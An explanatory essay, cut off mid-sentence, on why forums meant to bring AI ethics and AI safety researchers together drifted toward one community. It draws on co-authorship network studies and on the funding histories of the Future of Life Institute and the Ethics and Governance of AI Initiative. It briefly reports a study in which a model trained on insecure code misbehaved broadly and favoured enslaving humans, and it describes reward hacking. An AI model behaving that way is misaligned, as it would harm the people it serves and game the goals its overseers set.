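# Why Forums Meant for Both AI Ethics and AI Safety Drifted Toward One of Them

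## The two research communities and the five proposed causes of drift

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who study how artificial intelligence can do harm. The ethics community studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social harms of AI systems. The safety community studies AI that pursues goals nobody intended ("misaligned" AI), AI that people cannot control, and catastrophic misuse, including the risk of human extinction. The two overlap in subject matter and somewhat in membership, but they have mostly worked apart. Since about 2015, the organisers of various conferences, partnerships and government summits have tried to bring the two together. Many of these forums came to serve mainly one community, and some came to serve neither.

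### What each community studies

A typical AI ethics question is whether a language model that screens job applications treats otherwise identical candidates differently because of race. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on this, using pairs of profiles matched in education, work history, age and gender. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model, playing a hiring manager, answered yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. Only pairs that got different answers could show bias. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every later model tested showed either no significant gap or one favoring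 Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points.

A typical AI safety question is whether a narrow fault in training can worsen a model's behaviour in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained a model on the single task of writing code with security holes. The model then misbehaved on matters unrelated to code, and some of its answers favoured enslaving humans.

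The communities also explain failure differently. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that build old inequities into software and spread them. If a résumé screener were biased, a safety researcher would probably work on the model's training. An ethics researcher would also ask who chose to automate the decision and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

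The two communities' work overlaps. Betley and colleagues count earlier work on harmful stereotypes as safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticises defining the safety field by catastrophe and argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic risks and other risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers and found that both communities work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and gaps in governance.

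People often describe the split as "near-term" against "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, criticize these labels for conflating how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. Someone who studies how today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations is near-term about capabilities and long-term about impacts, so a conference talk on that work would be hard to put in either category.

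### Where each community grew up

AI ethics developed largely in academic workshops. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning had run for more than four years when a full conference grew out of it in February 2018. The organisers of that conference, FAT* (2018), expected over 450 people from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law to attend at New York University's law school. The conference was later renamed FAccT. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) traces the field to concern about the growing use of AI in decisions with serious social consequences.

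AI safety began with philosophical writing about superintelligence, especially by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roytburg and Miller credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with giving the field a technical agenda. One of the paper's five problems is reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, among the ideas that united the community. Members developed and spread those ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

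Only one of those five channels resembles an academic conference paper. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) noted that AI safety had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger AI meetings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who collected papers up to July 2025, still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, suggests that by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers shed academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

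### Why organisers wanted one room

The case for a shared forum was that the problems are connected. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the agenda behind an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, using input from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI. They covered unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons, as well as systems that might surpass humans at most cognitive tasks.

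Some technical problems, such as bad specifications, appear throughout the list. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can dump its dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. This is a nuisance in a vacuum cleaner, but the same kind of mistake could be dangerous in a far more capable system.

The agenda was less balanced than it looks, though. Its short-term half mentions race, class and gender in a passage about who loses from automation, but none of its headings covers discrimination by algorithms. That was a central subject for the fairness researchers a joint forum would need to attract.

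Others made the case on practical grounds. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that many AI researchers think the social effects of their work are someone else's job. People worried about present effects and those worried about distant ones both want to change that, so they could stop arguing with each other and try to persuade the rest of the field. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* likewise calls the apparent disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. In policy, *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

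### The two standing complaints

People on the ethics side complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Baum quotes an early version from a 2016 newspaper article by Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft: "this hand-wringing is a distraction from the very real problems". Roytburg and Miller spell out the reasoning: talent, money and attention are finite, and extinction is speculative and improbable, whereas AI already harms marginalised people. On this view, work on extinction risk postpones justice for them.

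One reply is to dispute the moral weighting. Baum explains that if all lives count equally, then future lives arguably count too, and there could be vastly more of them, so even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention. Baum admits that this can seem harsh and notes that, ironically, the same principle of equality underlies opposition to racial bias.

Another reply disputes the premise that the two subjects compete. Baum argues that for people with this long-term outlook, transformative AI competes for attention with nuclear war and global warming, not with present-day AI. A donor who gave up on AI extinction risk might fund work on pandemics rather than algorithmic fairness. This seems right about some donors, but it applies less to a forum. A two-day conference has a fixed number of speaking slots, so a panel on superintelligence can displace one on policing.

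Safety researchers complain that ethics work is too hard to turn into engineering, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. On this view, a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but still give an engineer nothing definite to change in a model's design or training. This is a fair criticism of parts of the field, but not of the résumé audit, which yields a number and a margin of error, or of the FAT* 2018 prize paper that quantified the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in classifiers. Many ethics researchers would also reject the standard itself, since the remedies they favour include regulation and giving affected people a part in design, which are changes to institutions and may not involve the code.

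Safety researchers hear a similar objection about their own subject. Andrew Ng, a mainstream AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Much of the early hostility to long-term concerns came from mainstream researchers who feared for the field's respectability, so AI ethics was not its only source.

### What would count as drift

A mixed forum is a body or event whose founding documents, sponsors or programme deliberately include both communities. Drift is a lasting change in a mixed forum's programme, participants or money toward one community, compared with its founding mix. Showing drift requires records from the forum's start and from several later years, because one lopsided year is weak evidence. Useful records cover sponsors, programme topics, participants and board members, spending, and outputs such as reports and guidelines.

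Two professional societies for AI and computing launched the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in February 2018. Its first call for papers covered both ethics and safety, inviting work on fairness and jobs alongside value alignment, human-level AI and "controlling AI". If the last three topics faded from later programmes, that would be drift. FAT* met in the same month with a narrower focus on the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithmic systems. If its later programmes contained very little on extinction, that would show a one-sided forum but not drift, because FAT* never set out to cover extinction.

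Partnership on AI's *About Us* page describes a convening body, meaning an organisation whose main work is to bring others together, and lists "Safety-Critical AI" among its themes. The text under that heading is about fields such as health care and transport, and does not mention loss of control over advanced systems. The safety community was not absent, since Bostrom publicly welcomed the Partnership's launch, but the heading alone is poor evidence of a founding commitment to that community.

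Two other patterns can look like drift. If safety research grows everywhere, its share of a forum's programme may rise without anyone steering it, so the forum's numbers need to be compared with those for the wider field. A forum can also keep a steady balance between the two communities while they sit in separate sessions and fail to engage with each other's arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this failure to mix "compartmentalized coexistence".

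### Industry against civil society

The division between ethics and safety is distinct from the one between industry and civil society, the non-profit, rights and advocacy groups that belong neither to government nor to companies. The two are easy to confuse because many advocacy groups work on present harms and several leading AI companies talk about catastrophic risk, but each research community has people on both sides. In the ethics community, Crawford made the distraction complaint while working for Microsoft, and FAT* 2018 took money from Google and Facebook Research. In the safety community, the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced models was directed at AI companies.

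A forum can therefore move between industry and civil society without changing its balance between fairness and extinction. The Partnership on AI began in late 2016 under researchers from large technology companies, and added six non-profit board members in 2017. Data & Society (2017), a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, joined that May in the belief that research grounded in social context could inform policy and design. These additions moved the Partnership toward civil society, and the later resignation of the digital-rights group Access Now moved it back a little toward industry. Neither change shows whether the agenda shifted toward fairness or extinction.

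### Five proposed causes

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) accepts that money and competition contribute to the wider divide between the communities, but calls it simplistic to blame the divide on them alone. Five causes might make a particular forum drift toward one community.

Funder priorities may cause drift because foundations and donors pay for the research, travel and events they care about, and organisers shape the programme around what they can afford. If so, forums should drift toward safety where donors worry about existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), and toward ethics where they worry about present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding may be a main driver of open hostility between the communities, but they did not test this.

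Corporate members pay dues, fill board seats and can soften any output that would restrict their products. Red lines, meaning uses of AI that a group wants banned whatever the safeguards, would clearly be at risk. Corporate membership should therefore clearly pull a forum toward industry, but it could favor either ethics or safety. Companies may prefer modest guidance on current products, or they may exploit talk of powerful and uncontrollable AI for financial gain, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas warn in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*.

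Civil-society exits, one of the proposed causes, occur when advocacy groups leave a forum because they decide their influence no longer justifies the staff time. The forum then loses some of its most insistent voices on present harms. This should move it away from ethics and toward industry, although an exit may also be a response to drift that has already happened.

Publishing rewards can cause drift without any decision by organisers or sponsors. Researchers send their work where colleagues will read it and employers will credit it. An ethics researcher gets readers and credit from a conference on AI and society, while a safety researcher may do better with a large machine-learning conference, a preprint or a forum post. If this explanation is right, mixed academic conferences should drift toward ethics, and government summits, which do not publish research papers, should be unaffected.

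One proposed cause is that extinction risk became politicized after 2023, meaning that a research position on it came to mark membership of a political camp. Bristow and colleagues describe how such sorting makes people easier to stereotype and leaves fewer who will say in public that the other side has a point. Speakers may then refuse invitations from the other camp, and governments may build events around the camp they favour. If this is the cause, forums should drift quickly toward whichever community the host favours, and may drift back when the host changes. Politicization after 2023 cannot explain drift that began earlier.

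## How separate the two communities are

If safety and ethics researchers rarely work together anywhere, a forum where the two groups ignore each other may only reflect the wider field. Two pairs of researchers have tried to measure how separate the two communities are, one by looking at who writes papers with whom and the other by checking whether papers discuss the other side at all. Both found a wide gap, though the headline numbers make it look wider than the data support.

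### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller released their study in December 2025, and it appeared in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on natural language processing, and three on ethics or trustworthy systems. They drew up lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept papers that matched at least one keyword. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

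Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers (a score of 1), 2,959 pure ethics papers (a score of 0) and 609 mixed papers (anything in between). They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

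Their main measure is homophily, the share of ties (here, co-authorships) that join members of the same group. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than the other two because it counts each tie between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher only once, while the separate figures count that tie against both groups.

### What 83.1% amounts to

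Because of that double counting, the three percentages reveal the mix of ties behind them. What follows is a derivation from the published percentages, not something Roytburg and Miller report. Suppose that every author counts as either safety or ethics, and that for each cross tie there are S ties between two safety authors and E ties between two ethics authors. Then:

- S / (S + 1) = 0.735, so S is about 2.8.
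- E / (E + 1) = 0.682, so E is about 2.1.
- Overall homophily is (S + E) / (S + E + 1), or about 4.9 / 5.9, which gives the published 83.1%.

Out of 100 co-authorships, then, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the groups.

The share of same-group ties is the simplest of the many measures listed in *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025). Several of the others correct for chance, because two groups would still have plenty of same-group ties if people formed ties regardless of group. Each tie has two ends, and in this network about 55.3% of the ends belong to safety authors and 44.7% to ethics authors. If the ends were paired at random, the expected share of same-group ties would be 0.553² + 0.447², or about 51%. That is the baseline against which the observed 83% should be compared.

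Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* proposed measures for this kind of comparison. The standard one divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, so random mixing scores 0 and complete separation scores 1. Here the score is (83.1 − 50.6) / (100 − 50.6), or about 0.66, which is still strong separation.

### The half of the authors who are mixed

The calculation above used two labels, but Roytburg and Miller use three. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 27% are pure safety, 22% are pure ethics and 51% are mixed. Their definition of homophily mentions only safety–safety and ethics–ethics ties, so it matters a lot how they treated the mixed authors.

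The calculation almost certainly used two labels. Roytburg and Miller report these three percentages for each of ten versions of their networks, some with the best-connected authors removed, and the two-label arithmetic reproduces all ten sets to within rounding. But the calculation can't simply have left out the mixed authors. By definition, a pure safety author has only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author has only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written a paper together. Without mixed authors, homophily would have been 100%. Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to the side nearer that author's score.

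If so, the 83.1% is the share of co-authorships between people who lean the same way, many of whom have published in both keyword categories. That is a weaker finding than Roytburg and Miller suggest when they describe the figure as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". "Mixed" is also a loose label, since someone with ten safety papers and one stray ethics keyword would qualify. The 51% therefore doesn't show that half the field is working to connect the two communities, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are completely separate.

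There is also some circularity, because authors' labels come from their papers and co-authors share at least one paper. They will tend to get the same label even if nobody cares which group they work with. If a coin flip decided whether each paper was safety or ethics, two authors with three papers each, one of them joint, would have the same majority label 62.5% of the time, not 50%. Roytburg and Miller found that their result was far outside what chance would produce in networks with shuffled labels. But they shuffled the authors' labels, which removes this built-in agreement from the shuffled networks. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again.

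They also built a second network that mostly avoids the problem. It links two papers if they share an author. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, against about 52% for random mixing, or roughly 0.40 on the corrected scale. For safety papers alone it is 46.5%, so more than half of their links are to ethics papers. This network is probably the better guide to how separate the two literatures are, and it shows a real but moderate separation.

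Whether a paper counted as safety or ethics still depended on the keywords alone. The safety list includes "explainability" and the ethics list includes "AI governance", so a paper on the explanations owed to rejected loan applicants could count as safety, and one on international control of superintelligence could count as ethics. In a test on hand-labelled papers, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, which is why Roytburg and Miller added the language model. They used it only to filter out papers that didn't belong in the study, and its results closely matched the judgments of human annotators.

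Even a perfect measure of homophily would not explain why people work with their own group. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) separates choice homophily, a preference for one's own group, from homophily that results from who is available. For example, a doctoral student in a fairness lab will mostly write papers with fairness researchers, whatever the student thinks of AI safety.

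### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller also studied the researchers whose co-authorships connect the two communities. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between a safety author and an ethics author, for many such pairs. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors appear in 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% appear in 88.1%. (The abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.) They concluded that exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a handful of people.

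But most co-authorship networks have a few very well-connected people, and short paths between almost any two groups will run through them. Roytburg and Miller compared the network with two altered versions. In one, they kept the ties but randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but rewired the ties.

| Best-connected authors removed | Paths through top 1%: actual | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties | Paths through top 5%: actual | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
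|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths. The difference of 5.1 points is statistically significant but small, so the concentration mostly reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general rather than anything particular to safety and ethics.

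The evidence for fragility is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller emphasize that the top 1%'s share falls to zero once 100 authors are removed, but it also falls to zero in both random versions of the network. They also write that connections decay far faster in the real network than in the comparisons. For the top 1%, the decay is only modestly faster when the first 50 authors are removed, with their share falling by 45 points, against 39 with shuffled labels and 35 with rewired ties. For the top 5%, the claim is false, because their share falls by 37 points after 200 removals, against 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties.

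Path lengths are better evidence of a gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are that close, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher. The ethics community seems to be loosely connected internally, which explains some of its apparent distance from safety. By seven steps, the difference between cross-group and same-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

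### Whether papers discuss the other side

Co-authorship misses much of the contact between the communities, because someone can read, cite and argue with the other community for years without writing a paper with any of its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the text of the 3,555 papers in their dataset, about half from each field. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and the AI, Ethics, and Society conference from 2018 to July 2025. The safety papers come from an earlier review, 35 labs and various individual researchers.

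They sorted the papers into four modes of engagement:

- Radical confrontation is an attempt to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement means leaving the other side's positions alone.
- Compartmentalized coexistence means acknowledging both sets of concerns without confronting the disagreements between them.
- Critical bridging means working through those disagreements in search of common ground.

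To sort the papers, a language model read each one and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, with supporting quotations. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The integration score measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Papers high on both count as bridging, those high only on engagement as confrontation, and those high only on integration as coexistence.

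This method classifies 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, 59 papers as bridging, 32 as confrontational and 72 as in coexistence. The safety side produced 38 of the bridging papers, and the ethics side produced 26 of the confrontational ones. These numbers are small, but they fit the complaints each community makes about the other. The distraction argument is an objection to the whole safety agenda, so a paper that makes it is likely to look confrontational.

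The sorting is only moderately reliable. On 272 papers that a person checked independently, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. The rare modes contain so few papers that a modest error rate could noticeably change their totals. Only a much higher error rate could overturn the finding that most papers don't engage with the other field.

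The meaning of that finding is less clear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but under their scoring instructions, a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never addresses the other field as a field, even if it covers topics that field cares about. An engineer who improves a method for detecting hacked inputs has no obvious reason to mention the debate with AI ethics, so leaving it out doesn't amount to a refusal. Most papers in most fields are probably disengaged from neighbouring fields in this sense. Without a comparison, such as the share of privacy papers that discuss fairness research as a field, it is hard to tell whether 95.4% is unusually high.

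Disengaged papers share some subject matter with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tagged every paper with the risks and remedies it covers, using a separate list for each field. On disengaged safety papers, 28% of the tags came from the ethics list, and on disengaged ethics papers, 17% came from the safety list.

The papers that confront the other side and those that build bridges also discuss similar topics. About 44% of each deal with how to think about catastrophe and whether the usual framing is right. Across all the papers in the three rare modes, 71% of the positions coded are endorsements of a risk or a remedy, and 1.4% are outright rejections. People who take up the argument seem to disagree mainly about emphasis and conditions.

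### A divide over methods

Part of the gap may be between kinds of research, and only indirectly between safety and ethics. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both communities and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies with human participants less, and they collaborated across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at a conference meant for both communities, so respondents were probably more open to the other side than most researchers, and the wider field may well be more divided.

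In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) found a matching difference in published work. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro criticize the safety community, arguing that its definition of safety leaves out anti-Black racism. But they stated in advance what results would count against them, and the gap they found is very large.

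If differences in method explain much of the divide, putting everyone in the same building won't do much to close it. Someone who runs automated tests on models and someone who interviews benefit claimants may have little to offer each other as co-authors, even if they get on well.

### Whether the gap is changing

Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of papers into one network, so their figures cannot show whether the two communities were moving apart or together. The figures also don't describe any particular forum, so they cannot show whether one drifted. The separation they found is compatible with most of the proposed causes. Separate funding would produce it, as would separate publishing rewards or simply different training.

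Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how similar safety papers were to ethics papers in each year by turning each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similarity has risen, mainly because safety papers have moved toward the typical ethics paper. They suggest that the fields may be converging, but also that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. A third possible explanation is that both communities now write mostly about language models, which would make their vocabularies more similar even if their views stayed the same.

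A more serious limit for the study of forums is that they count every paper at two conferences as ethics. Their ethics papers include one from 2025 on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, which they elsewhere treat as typical safety work. Their count of ethics papers would be the same if either conference had filled up with safety papers or lost the ones it began with.

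Silva and Oduro avoided this by classifying each paper by its content, wherever it appeared. Only 63 of their 2,182 safety papers were at the three ethics conferences in their sample, but those conferences accounted for just 1,708 of the 69,290 papers. Over those six years, safety made up about 3.7% of the papers at the ethics conferences and about 3.1% at the seven large technical conferences, so it was no rarer at the ethics conferences than in AI research generally.

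Their yearly figures also give a baseline for judging individual forums. Across all ten conferences, safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Some of this growth comes from their definition of safety, which covers work on highly capable systems and puts reliability research on narrower models in a separate category. There were few such systems to study in 2020. Still, an academic conference whose share of safety papers rose from one in 200 to one in 16 over those years would only have kept pace with the field.

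## Funders who also convene: the Future of Life Institute and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

Separate funding may be one reason safety and ethics researchers mostly publish apart. Two funders of the late 2010s are useful cases because each paid for both research and meetings. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from technology, first held conferences that covered jobs and law as well as superintelligence, then narrowed them to advanced AI. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative gave out about $23 million between 2017 and 2022, nearly all of it for work on AI ethics.

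### Three conferences

FLI held its first AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. FLI, Jaan Tallinn (a founder of both Skype and FLI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge helped pay for it. Journalists could not attend, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission, so the main evidence is the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Some talks and much fuller programmes were published from the later meetings, at Asilomar in California and then in Puerto Rico again.

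| Meeting | Title | Main sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges | Economic effects; building human-level AI; intelligence explosion; law and ethics |
| Asilomar, January 2017 | Beneficial AI 2017 | Economics; building human-level AI; superintelligence; law, policy and ethics |
| Puerto Rico, January 2019 | Beneficial AGI 2019 | Long-term goals; technical safety; strategy and governance; action items |

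Half of the main sessions at the 2015 meeting were about advanced AI. Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom spoke in the session on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. The other half covered automation, legal liability for self-driving cars, and military and financial systems. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, accurately described the meeting as covering both short- and long-term issues. But the short-term half had little to do with the fairness research then developing in workshops, and none of the session descriptions mentions discrimination.

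FLI's organisers did engage with that subject. In February 2016 Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, were among four people who convened a workshop at Harvard Law School. Bates's *Computers Gone Wild* lists algorithmic decision-making, particularly in law, among the workshop's topics, along with jobs and autonomous weapons.

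The Asilomar conference a year later was the most mixed of the three. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), its 146 attendees included Anthony Romero, president of the American Civil Liberties Union. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) also lists Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, Meredith Whittaker, and Kate Crawford, who the year before had called worry about superintelligence a distraction. Crawford spoke on a panel about AI and law. The organisers asked that day's speakers how to make legal systems, treaties and algorithms fairer, which is much closer to the ethics community's interests than anything on the 2015 programme.

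Both conferences led to a document for people to sign. The first led to FLI's open letter on research priorities, and the second to the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. FLI drafted the principles from existing reports, surveyed attendees before the meeting, revised the list, and then had small groups discuss it at Asilomar. The second principle calls for research funding on "thorny questions in computer science, economics, law, ethics, and social studies". When FLI later referred to the principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans at all cognitive tasks, it cited only the last five.

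In 2019 AGI became the subject of the whole conference. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) lists panels on whether to build superintelligence, what should happen to humans, who or what should be in control, and whether AGI should be conscious. There was still a panel on work, but it asked how people could live well if AGI made all of them unemployable. The programme doesn't list Crawford, Whittaker, or anyone from the ACLU or Human Rights Watch. FLI's conferences are by invitation only, according to its *Asilomar AI Principles* page, but it is unclear whether FLI did not invite them or they declined.

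Gronlund, writing for FLI, gave a friendly reason for the change, saying that so many groups were now working to make AI safe and beneficial "today and in the near future" that FLI wanted to look further ahead. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which took part, repeated this explanation in *CSER at the Beneficial AGI 2019 Conference*.

### What FLI's grants paid for

FLI's grants narrowed in the same way, about a year earlier. Musk had pledged $10 million in response to the open letter, and FLI issued its first call for proposals in early 2015. Communications of the ACM reported that applicants could come from computer science, public policy, law, ethics, economics or education, provided they aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial and not just more capable. Nearly 300 applied. FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, as it announced in *$11M AI safety research program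 launched*. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, contributed $1,186,000 of this.

More than a fifth of the money went to one grant, $1.5 million for Bostrom's planned centre on AI strategy. Many of the technical projects were clearly safety research. One group studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests, and several others studied how machines might learn what people want by watching them. But grants also went to Peter Asaro for work on who is liable when autonomous systems cause harm, Michael Webb for work on AI's economic effects, and Heather Roff for work on human control of weapons. Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for a summit on AI and the future of work.

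FLI limited its second round of grants to AGI. Its call, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), required every project to concern AGI directly or be a necessary step toward making it safe and beneficial. FLI explained that the field had gained many new institutions and potential funders since 2015, but that many of them worked on immediate or fairly short-term issues, and few resources went to AGI.

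FLI's second grant round divided $2 million among ten projects, including work on controlling a theoretical "universal" AI, on utility functions for AGI, and on inferring human values from behaviour. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten project titles, none of which mentions jobs, liability or weapons. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, called the round "more narrowly focused" than the first.

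FLI still funded the social sciences. It expected to spend roughly 30% of the money on economics, law, ethics, policy, education and similar work. Two grants, one for a programme on AI governance and the other for research on incentives in an AI race, made up a quarter of the total. But FLI no longer funded work on systems that already existed or soon would, so a lawyer probably could not have got a grant to study sentencing software.

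FLI's own pages therefore show that its focus narrowed. It seems fair to call this drift, although a single grant round and a single conference would be weak evidence that the change lasted. FLI's best-known later project, the 2023 pause letter, also suggests that it did. The founders' basic aim may not have changed, since Communications of the ACM described FLI in early 2015 as an organisation "working to mitigate existential risks facing humanity". FLI began with a wide programme and moved closer to that purpose once others had taken up the nearer-term subjects.

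### A fund for the ethics side

The founders of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative had a different purpose, which was for people to develop and use AI in line with "social values of fairness, human autonomy, and justice". Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the initiative in 2022 for the consultancy Caribou Digital, list four donors. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Luminate, a foundation that grew out of the Omidyar Group, gave $10 million each. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation $1 million.

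Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab anchored the Initiative. They received $14,482,436 of the $23,325,884 it awarded, or 62%, with $8.3 million going to Berkman Klein and $6.2 million to the Media Lab. The Initiative's director, Tim Hwang, and the two anchors found 29 other recipients through their own networks, who received $8.1 million in all. The remaining $750,000 went to the winners of an open competition on AI and the news.

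Only about 3% of the money was open to people the organisers didn't already know. The organisers wanted to act quickly, in what they called a "Silicon Valley mindset", without an overly formal selection process. Universities and other academic institutions received 80% of the funding, while four advocacy groups, including Access Now and the ACLU of Massachusetts, shared about 5%. Only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States.

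One of the smaller grants may have had the most lasting effect on where researchers meet. The Initiative gave $166,714, about 0.7% of its total, to the organisers of the workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Etulain and colleagues report that the money helped them turn a small annual workshop, attached to larger machine-learning meetings, into an independent conference, now called FAccT. The conference also had company sponsors. Solon Barocas, one of the organisers, told the evaluators of "countless stories" of people, usually from different disciplines, who met there and then wrote a paper together for the following year.

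The Initiative also supported larger one-off meetings. It gave $662,000 to AI Now, the research institute that Crawford and Whittaker founded. AI Now's 2017 symposium had an audience of 299, with another 390 people on the waiting list. Both founders had been at Asilomar six months earlier. Also in 2017, Berkman Klein and a Brazilian institute hosted more than 170 people from over 40 countries at a symposium on AI and inclusion.

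### Whether the Initiative built a community

Berkman Klein and the Media Lab had promised a "common roof" for people from universities, civil society and industry. They wanted to close the gaps between those who build AI and those who understand its social and legal effects, and between experts and the public. Because they didn't set out to close the gap between ethics and safety, the Initiative doesn't count as a mixed forum in the sense used here, and its lack of safety work is not drift. It is still a useful test of whether money can hold a community together when most of its members already share a goal.

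Some of the people Etulain and colleagues interviewed said that a community "definitely exists" and that the anchors had contributed to it. Others saw a healthy field but thought that computer science and social science had never really come together. The evaluators could not determine which view was right, partly because the Initiative had never defined who belonged to the community or what it was for. They did find that more people and institutions were working on AI ethics than before, and that the Initiative had contributed to this growth.

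But they also found that the Initiative made no official effort to bring its projects together. Its structure and incentives did not lead to sustained collaboration even between Berkman Klein and the Media Lab, which are in the same city and had $14.5 million between them. Grantees did sometimes attend each other's meetings.

This evidence is probably biased in the Initiative's favour. The foundation that managed the Initiative's money commissioned the evaluation, 25 of the 30 interviews were with grantees, and only 8 of the 37 organisations that received the survey answered it. Grantees have some reason to speak well of a programme that funded them. If this group was unsure that a community existed, a more neutral sample would probably have been no more positive.

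### From a donor's goal to a conference programme

A funder can shift a forum without instructing anyone to leave out a subject. The process has four steps:

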